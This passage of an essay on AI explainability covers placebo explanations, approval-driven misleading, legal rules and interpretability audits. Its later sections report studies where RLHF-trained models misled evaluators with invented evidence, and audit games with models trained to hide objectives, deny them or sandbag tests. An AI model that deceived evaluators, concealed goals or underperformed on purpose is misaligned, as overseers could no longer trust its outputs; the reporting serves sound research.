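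The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, since the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, combines the results for the two kinds of favour. In the combined results, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5 to 50 per cent, but the standard error of the difference was 11 points, so it could easily be chance. The post also describes a partial replication from 1985, with different wording, in which the effect did not appear. The original researchers replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one popular books repeat.

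Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea with a phone app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebos, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw fuller explanations that mentioned calories and the app's certainty. Both groups that saw explanations gave higher ratings than the group without them on nearly all the questions about trust. Four people in each of those two groups chose the salad, while nobody without an explanation did.

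With ten people in each group, this is only a hint. The placebo text also included a promise that following the recommendation would give the best result, and the four who followed it said they wanted the best result for the mother. That promise is a claim about the advice, so the placebo had some content. The researchers had only mocked up the app, so the "real" explanations did not describe any algorithm's calculations. There was also no correct lunch, so the experiment could measure trust and obedience but not accuracy.

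Empty or misleading explanations don't always persuade people, either. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that, in an image classification task, people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winners from losers among Eurovision songs. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

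A defender of the performance view can reply that an explanation should get credit only for what it adds beyond a placebo. Eiband and colleagues recommend this comparison, and Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) made it in *Beyond Satisfaction*, using a task that has right answers. Their 189 participants chose the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the American public pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each answer. One group also read useful explanations that reflected how the pension calculator worked, another read placebo explanations, and a third got no explanation. All three groups then solved ten new cases without help.

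People who had read the useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read placebos (p = 0.0025), while the placebo group did no better than the group with no explanations. Yet people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the difference in errors.

The benefit over no explanation was less clear. People given useful explanations earned significantly higher bonuses, which shrank with each year of error, but the reduction in their errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The placebo group did slightly worse than the group given no explanation, though this could be chance. If a placebo distracts people, an explanation can beat it without being much use, so a trial needs both comparison groups.

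*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested the same three conditions on two language models instead of human readers. One of them, GPT-4o, was right in 36.7 per cent of cases with no explanation, 43.3 per cent with a real one and 40.0 per cent with a placebo. Without the placebo for comparison, the real explanation would seem to have added 6.6 points, but the empty placebo text added half as much. None of these differences was significant, and they are weak evidence about human readers, but they show how a placebo can change the estimate of an explanation's benefit.

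Even comparing the real heatmap with a placebo made of random patches doesn't rule out that the doctor is simply deferring to the classifier. The real heatmap may look more professional, so the doctor may accept the classifier's output more often and score higher without learning anything from the heatmap. A heatmap from a different film would be a fairer placebo, because it would look just as convincing.

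With these precautions, the performance view can deal with placebos, because it now counts only the part of the gain that comes from the explanation's content. The vendor's false red patches would still pass even though they misdescribe what the classifier did, since they carry useful information about which films to distrust.

### Convincing people and informing them

An explanation can contain plenty of information and still mislead people if its designer chose that information because users would find it convincing. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user's preferences or knowledge. If users misunderstand the model, explanations that agree with their misunderstanding may score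 better in evaluations that rely on their reactions. If journals publish the highest-scoring methods and researchers copy them, the field may drift towards persuasion without anyone intending or noticing it.

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, repeat the warning that human evaluation favours simple descriptions and can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They think it is unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits users can't understand. But passengers are better off with a simplified description like Páez's subway map, even though it would be persuasive by Herman's definition. Herman proposes that engineers first build the most faithful explanation they can, perhaps a decision tree 40 levels deep, and check its accuracy. They would then cut it down to the 10 levels that someone might read.

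*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) describes an experiment that included some convincing explanations of wrong answers. One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The source text gives "Khagan", but the language model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The heatmap used to explain this answer highlighted "posthumously declared", which seems to support it. Other participants saw explanations written by ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

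Each of the 136 participants judged eight answers, four of them wrong. They accepted 95 per cent of the right answers and 48 per cent of the wrong ones. People who trusted the AI more judged fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38), and so did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26).

The experiment's design accounts for some of this. Half the machine's answers were wrong, so someone who accepted them all would score 50 per cent, whereas they would score 90 per cent with a machine that is right nine times out of ten. The experiment also found no significant difference in accuracy between the types of explanation, or between explanations and none, and Pafla and colleagues say that it was too small to detect slight effects. It is good evidence that people can feel helped without being more accurate, but weak evidence that the explanations they liked made them less accurate.

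Developers can also make a model more persuasive by training it on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kinds of output that people rate highly. They used small language models, now long out of date. Some answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and others wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

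For the questions, the researchers trained the models on predicted human ratings. For the programs, they approximated human judgement by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests available. Evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests themselves.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
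| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the outputs were hardly more often correct. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent as much time as before or slightly more, so laziness doesn't explain the rise in approval. These arguments defended an answer without describing how the model worked, so they weren't explanations of the machine. Still, training explanation software on ratings could well have the same effect.

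There is a good reply in the same experiment. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for true correctness instead of approval, its outputs improved and it misled people far less often. The researchers could detect the problem only because they compared the evaluators' judgements with known answers. Evaluators misjudged the programs 31.3 per cent of the time before the model was trained on approval and 45.7 per cent afterwards. Measuring team performance would therefore have revealed a failure that looked like a success when judged by approval.

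This reply depends on someone knowing the right answer. For a chest X-ray, later tests may provide it. If nobody will know for years whether a decision was right, approval may be the only measure available, and Herman's worry fully applies.

Approval can even reverse when the task changes. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right three times out of four, explained its answers by showing either four similar plates of food or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people only predicted what the AI would answer. In another, 102 people answered the question themselves, 65 of them with the AI's explanations.

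| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made the decisions themselves preferred the ingredient list, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates (p = 0.01). A developer who tested only simulatability would have found no difference between the two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict the AI's answer can't avoid studying the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it. They also found that explanations raised accuracy from 68 to 74 per cent (p = 0.02), but only 19 people saw the AI's answer without an explanation,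 and there was no placebo.

These results support testing people on the real task, as the performance view requires, but they also show that a total score can hide important differences. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, the figures in the table give a total of about 74 per cent correct with similar plates and 73 per cent with the ingredient list, so the 15-point difference in catching mistakes almost disappears. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time and people behaved the same way, the total would be higher with the ingredient list, at 79 per cent against 77, although the 3-point advantage behind that result, on cases the AI gets right, could be chance. A hospital that has a doctor check the classifier for mistakes therefore has another reason to keep a separate score for the films the classifier misreads.

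### Skills that fade and faults that are rare

A trial measures what doctors can do now, with skills they mostly learned before the classifier arrived. Suppose the classifier gets 90 films out of 100 right. The doctor catches 4 of its 10 mistakes and wrongly overrules it on 2 other films, so together they get 92 right. Some years later, she has stopped reading films closely and accepts every output. The team still gets 90 right, but if the classifier broke down, she might get 65 right on her own instead of the 80 she used to manage. Losing a skill because a machine does the work is called deskilling. An explanation could speed up deskilling by making outputs easier to accept, or slow it down by helping her learn something about each film.

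The obvious remedy is to test the doctor without the machine as well. Michie's ultra-strong criterion already required this, and Shymanski and colleagues did so by removing the explanations before the test. People who had read useful explanations earned higher bonuses on their own, so an explanation can build a skill. But they practiced for at most seven and a half minutes and took the test immediately afterward. They also had to answer each case before they saw the explanation. A doctor who sees the classifier's output first, every working day for years, may learn much less, and such a short experiment can't show what will happen to her skills.

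The order of those steps may matter a lot. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made more accurate final decisions when they had to give their own answer before seeing the machine's. A hospital that adopted this rule would also keep its doctors in practice, but lose some of the time the classifier was supposed to save.

A defender of the performance view can say that the trial was too short. If the hospital's task is to diagnose patients well for ten years, including the days when the classifier is out of order, a doctor who can no longer read a film will lower the score. This answer is coherent, but a hospital can't wait ten years before deciding what to buy. It needs other evidence in the meantime, and it would be useful to know whether its doctors can still say why a particular output is wrong.

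Rare faults cause a similar problem. If the classifier fails badly on one film in a thousand, a trial with 300 films has a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of including none of the films on which it fails. The hospital would need about 3,000 films for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and a single film would not show whether heatmaps help doctors notice the fault.

Evaluators can get round this by planting faults. In the experiment with huskies and wolves, the planted fault was that the classifier decided by the background, and participants had to work this out for themselves. A test like this is closer to what the hospital needs than one on faults that doctors already know about. It can't guarantee that the same explanation would expose a fault nobody has thought of, but it is probably the best evidence a trial can offer before anything has gone wrong.

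### Checking an answer and knowing why it is right

In July 2026 mathematicians learned that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, is false. The counterexample came out of work with the AI system Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is a constant other than zero, points that are close enough together never land on the same spot. The conjecture said that in this case no two points ever do, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

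- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is easy to check, because the three expressions reduce to z, 0 and 0 when x and y are both zero. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the whole example with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July, the day of the announcement.

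If the task was to find out whether the conjecture is true, people and machine had completed it that day. But the mathematician Terence Tao still wanted to know why the example works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he calls the verification "extremely quick" but says the formula looks like a "massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, all 1,329 of its coefficients other than the constant term have to be zero, while a general polynomial of the formula's degree has only 120 coefficients. Someone who does the calculation can see that the 1,329 coefficients are zero but not why.

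Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. This is why three points land on the same spot. Tao allows only pairs whose factors share no root. A small change to such a pair can't make the linear factor swap roots with the quadratic, so nearby pairs still give different cubics.

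The remaining step is to show that a suitable slice of this collection of pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Only one of the three types of slice works. Tao proves this by calculation but admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen ask instead why the formula contains these particular products of x, y and z. They find that some simple properties explain the products but not the numbers in front of them. As van Fraassen would expect, how much of the example still needs explaining depends on the question being asked.

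Neither account describes how Claude Fable arrived at the formula. People could accept the result without knowing this because they could check it without relying on the machine. The doctor has no comparable check for a diagnosis of pneumonia, so she has more reason to care how the classifier reached it.

Understanding why the formula works could itself be a task. An examiner could ask people to construct another counterexample, or to predict which changes would ruin this one. Someone who had followed Tao's argument would know which type of slice to choose, while someone who had only checked the determinant would have to guess. The examiner could then count correct answers, as a hospital counts correct diagnoses.

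If any question that tests understanding counts as a task, the performance view hardly differs from the relational view. Nyrup and Robinson hold only the relational view, and they already define understanding as the ability to draw the right inferences. If only the original task counts, the performance view is distinct but implausible. The conjecture was already settled when Tao wrote his account, so the account would have no explanatory value.

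The more modest claim that task success is good evidence of whether an explanation works still holds despite these objections, if researchers name the task before they run a trial and count right answers instead of satisfied users. But it does not cover people who have no task to perform, such as a loan applicant with a right to know why the bank refused her.

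## Do laws and standards ask for a feature of the machine or a result for people?

A bank may be satisfied with its loan program's overall results and still owe a refused applicant a reason. Philosophers disagree about why the bank would owe her a reason, and about whether the program itself has to be explainable for the bank to give one.

### Is accuracy enough?

Suppose the bank's loan officers decided 900 out of 1,000 applications correctly, and the program decides 950 correctly. Someone who judges procedures only by their outcomes will want the bank to use the program, even if nobody can explain it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) compares this position to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough.

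The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that outcomes matter more than explanations in medicine. As Buijsman summarises the argument, doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, so it is unreasonable to demand more of a machine. London adds that patients would suffer if hospitals chose a more explainable system that missed more diseases. He limits the argument to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. The argument is weaker for loans, because a bank chooses which facts may count against an applicant, and the applicant can ask the bank to defend that choice.

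Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. One of his examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and he thinks that accuracy is enough without reasons. But he thinks a refused loan requires an explanation because it can change the course of someone's life. Similarly, he would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started to dance. He concludes that banks should not use opaque machine learning to refuse loans.

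Robbins doesn't think explainable machine learning would solve the problem either. To check an explanation, someone at the bank has to know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that if the bank already knows this, it can write those considerations into an ordinary program and has no need for machine learning. But a bank may know that income and debts are relevant and that race is not, and still need data to find out how much weight income and debts should each get. A readable model of the kind Rudin recommends could learn those weights and display them.

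Buijsman answers the outcome argument by pointing out that a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings, so the decision's accuracy can differ from the program's. He describes a 2022 study in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was right 85 per cent of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75 per cent, apparently because they put in less effort.

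That shows that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that heatmap-style scores and counterfactuals have mostly failed to improve decisions. He replies that they also failed to help people predict the machine's outputs, so these experiments tested explanations that didn't explain much. The experiments on flat prices count against this reply, because the people who were best at predicting the model's outputs were no better at using it. A 2024 experiment in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot gives him stronger support. Those who saw only the chatbot's answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it when its accuracy dropped.

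His other outcome argument concerns mistakes discovered after the decision. Suppose the program refused the applicant because it had confused her with someone of the same name who has large debts. If the bank gives no reason, she doesn't know there is anything to correct. If it mentions the debts, she can prove they aren't hers, and the bank gains a good customer and learns about a fault. She might also accept every fact in her file but object to the reasoning, for instance because the program counted a year of parental leave as unemployment. She can't make that objection without knowing the reasoning. Overall statistics may show that the bank refuses too many women, but not whether her refusal was one of the 50 wrong decisions.

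Procedural arguments don't depend on any such gain. Relational accounts of justice hold that a defendant should have the chance to speak even if the court would reach the right verdict without hearing her. Buijsman finds the same idea in several defences of explainability. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's ability to plan around the rules that govern them and to hold others accountable for mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that people who use AI to exercise power over others owe them explanations, even if they use that power for the common good. On these accounts, the bank would owe the applicant a reason even if the refusal was correct and she could do nothing about it.

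Buijsman thinks that both kinds of argument require people to be able to explain the decision, which doesn't always mean explaining the machine. One health insurer lets an AI system approve clear claims and sends all the others to employees, who judge them without its help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected it. A bank could handle loan applications the same way, though it might lose some of the AI's accuracy on the hardest applications.

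The separation is less clear in another of Buijsman's examples, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. A radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and a woman was called back if either flagged it. If only the AI flagged her scan, the radiologist who read it cannot tell her why she has to come back. Buijsman regards the later diagnosis as the decision that needs explaining, but the woman may reasonably want a reason for the recall too.

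### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to a court in Vienna, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

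The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In a case about a credit assessment, an expert appointed by a Vienna court thought this meant the mathematical formula, the value assigned to the person for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person should also understand how the company used the data.

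By this standard, a company could publish its entire algorithm and still not have explained anything to her. A complex calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible explanation that had no part in the decision. In the terms of the 2025 ISO/IEC specification, she is entitled to the rationale and not just a justification.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company tells her that she would have passed with an address in the next district, she knows that her address counted against her and can argue that it shouldn't have. But a company can usually choose among several true counterfactuals. If it tells her only that a higher income would have been enough, she may never find out about the address.

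The Court of Justice of the European Union says the main purpose of the right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. The person affected must be able to challenge the decision, but the explanation doesn't fail if she challenges it and loses. The ruling therefore requires a result for a person, namely understanding, and fits the relational view much better than the performance view. It also requires the explanation to be faithful, which somebody has to check against the machine. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

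### Three articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the companies that make them (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers).

Article 13, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This combines a feature of the machine with a result for people, much like the account of explainability as a disposition, because the design is judged by what the deployer can do. The article does not require every system to produce explanations. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

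Article 14, also in the European Commission's text, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. A stop button is a feature of the machine, but awareness of overreliance is a state of the overseer's mind. An overseer can be aware of the danger and still accept a wrong output late in a long shift.

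Article 86, in the European Commission's text, applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If the refused applicant meets these conditions, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the bank and concerns the decision, as Robbins and Buijsman recommend. A bank could in principle comply while using an opaque program, provided its staff could give the main elements of the decision without examining the program's inner workings.

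The GDPR right in the Austrian case covers decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions a loan officer makes based on a program's output. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Unlike the Austrian ruling, Article 86 doesn't specify what the explanation should enable the person to do. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

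Article 86 covers only systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. A chest X-ray classifier is normally high-risk because it is a medical device or part of one, not because Annex III lists it. So the patient from the earlier examples would usually have no right under Article 86, although Articles 13 and 14 would protect him indirectly through his doctor.

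An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of these duties. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 13 and 14. Those articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

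Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026, as listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* before the amendment. Its usefulness before December 2027 is uncertain, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

### Medical regulators and NIST

In 2021 the medical device regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten guiding principles for machine learning. Under one of them, when a person is involved in using a model, developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team rather than the model alone. They should also address how well people can interpret the model's outputs. Of these texts, this principle comes closest to the performance view, but it is nonbinding guidance on developing good medical devices and doesn't define explainability.

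The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Under a test that Congress made law in 2016, some of this software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other things, it is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The test therefore concerns the product, but describes it by what a professional should be able to do with it. The X-ray classifier wouldn't be exempt even if it explained its results, since software that analyses medical images can't qualify.

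The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two kinds of requirement most clearly. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that a system should:

- provide evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- provide explanations that the intended audience can understand;
- provide explanations that correctly reflect how it reached its outputs;
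- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

An engineer can test the first, third and fourth principles on the machine, but the second depends on the audience. A heatmap could satisfy the third principle for both a doctor and a patient, but the second only for the doctor. None of the four covers whether anyone makes better decisions.

| Text | Who has to act | What it asks for | Type |
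|---|---|---|---|
| EU ruling on credit scoring | company using the data | the person understands the principles actually applied | result for people |
| Article 13 | provider | design that lets deployers interpret the output | both |
| Article 14 | provider, with some measures left to the deployer | overseers are able to understand and override the system | both |
| Article 86 | deployer | clear explanation of the decision and the system's role | result for people |
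| Medical regulators' principle | developer | good performance by the human-AI team | result for people |
| US test for decision support software | developer | professionals can review the basis for a recommendation | both |
| NIST's principles | designer | reasons, intelligibility, faithfulness, known limits | both |

None of these texts treats explainability purely as a feature of the machine, as the 2022 definition in ISO/IEC 22989 came close to doing.

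### Users the regulator has never met

A regulator can inspect a classifier before anyone buys it. It can read the instructions, measure how faithful the heatmaps are and test the stop button. It can't yet observe the doctors who will use the classifier, some of whom the hospital may not have hired.

Suppose a manufacturer tests its classifier on 40 experienced radiologists, and 34 of them notice when it makes a planted mistake. A hospital then gives the classifier to junior doctors on night shifts, and only 20 of 40 notice the same mistake. A law that required a particular result from the manufacturer would make it responsible for the hospital's staffing, but if the law required only that the product display a heatmap, the manufacturer could comply with a useless one.

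The AI Act is meant to avoid both problems by requiring the provider to "enable" people to do certain things. Under Article 14, the provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. In the example, much would depend on whether the instructions specified that the classifier was for experienced radiologists.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that this division of labour works for overreliance. They argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes, and that a duty to make people aware of overreliance would be hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a provider has put a warning on the screen, but a doctor may stop reading it within two weeks.

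Technical standards could turn "sufficiently transparent" into something that inspectors can test, but the standards are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives this delay as one reason for amending the Act. Any such standard will have to specify which users take part in a test and what they must be able to do, or else measure only the machine. The staged assessment that FDA researchers have proposed for medical AI is one compromise. It checks the machine first and tests usefulness to professionals last. Even then, the regulator would need a way to find out after the sale whether ordinary users resemble the people in the test.

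The applicant's right to an explanation is easier to supervise, because a court can read what the bank told her and judge whether she could have understood it. But the right applies only after the decision, and enforcing it can be slow. In the Austrian case, a court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what the company had to tell the customer, but the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling.

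### A dog handler doesn't need a dog psychologist

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that the way soldiers and machines work together matters much more than explainability.

He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, heads for certain radio signals. Soldiers need to know when such a weapon will work and when it won't, and they can learn this in training without knowing why. For weapons with opaque AI, the value of an explanation depends on whether a person is supervising. Without a supervisor, nobody can read it during the mission, and even a supervisor may have only seconds to decide. That is too little time to read a full explanation, and a short one may omit the factor that is about to cause a mistake.

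Wood compares an opaque weapon to a combat dog. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it for a long time can usually tell what it will do and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food that is definitely there and sniffing for food that might be. He could describe the difference to a stranger as "faster and more frantic", but the stranger wouldn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general much better than Wood does and still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

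Wood also worries that explanations could do harm. Commanders might think that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the weapon, or that training on one system is enough for another. Explainability would then become a formality before deployment. His example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, after the ship's crew mistook the airliner for a fighter jet. He blames failures in teamwork, including overconfidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface, and thinks an explainable system would not have prevented them.

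He supports his argument with analogies and cases, not with experiments that compare better training with better explanations. The dog analogy is limited because a dog doesn't change overnight, whereas a software update could make much of a handler's experience obsolete. An explanation of what had changed would then be valuable. The Vincennes case is also less clear than he suggests, because a poor interface doesn't give its users information they can act on, and many writers on explainable AI would call that a failure to explain.

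Much of the disagreement comes from Wood's definition of explainability as the machine's ability to give reasons for its actions. Mueller and colleagues, in their review for DARPA, count being able to predict when an AI will go wrong as a sign that an explanation has succeeded. By that standard, Wood's handler has already gained much of what explanations are for through practice. On the performance view, a weapon would become more explainable whenever its handler trained for another month, although the weapon had not changed and nobody had explained anything. Wood avoids that odd result by distinguishing teaming from explainability.

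Wood still wants explanations for engineers, who need to know why a weapon behaved unexpectedly before they can repair it. After a mistaken attack, investigators and the families of the dead may also want to know why the weapon picked that target, and a handler who can say only that it usually behaves well can't explain that choice to them.

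## Does the argument apply to tools that look inside language models?

Engineers repairing a system need to know why it misbehaved, but a language model's output may not show the reason. Some researchers therefore study the network's internal signals. The reader of the explanation is then a researcher whose task is to find faults, so team performance is the share of faults that she and her tools find.

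### Putting words to a network's signals

This research is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind what neural networks can do, in order to accomplish concrete goals.

While a language model processes a text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the network uses each one for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock:

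a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here a is the list of activations, b is a constant list, dᵢ is the i-th pattern, which researchers call a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes the sum match a as closely as possible while keeping the fᵢ "sparse", meaning that nearly all of them are zero.

A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest and describing what they have in common. If those texts are all complaints about late deliveries, but the feature is also strong when the model answers a medical question, the researcher has a reason to look more closely. The label suggests how the network represented the words, whereas a heatmap would show only which words mattered. However, the label is a guess from a few examples, and the sum of the features never matches the activations exactly, so it leaves out some of what the network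 computed.

### Faults that somebody planted

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested such tools in an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

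The game tests people on something close to the real task, and the organisers know the right answer. But four teams is a small sample, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Later in 2025, a group that included Marks replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model decided whether any of them was right.

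| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
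| Records of conversations by an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the network. In these tools, the helper tries many different prompts and returns all the results, so part of their advantage may come from the extra attempts. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

An autoencoder did help in one case, with a model that expressed scepticism about laws regulating AI. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 run out of 16 by chatting alone and in 8 out of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. That is a clear success compared with using no tool, but the investigator found the behaviour in 15 runs with a much simpler method, which used a helper to write the start of the model's answers.

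A tool's value also depended on how the researchers had trained the model under investigation. Some models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Among models trained on documents and then with the weaker method, tools that look inside the network raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Among models trained with the stronger method, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The investigator and the task had not changed, so a tool's usefulness depends on the machine as well as on its user.

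Auditors may still need to look inside a model. In another auditing game from 2025, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The planted behaviours are also artificial. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave readable traces in its activations, and a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find.

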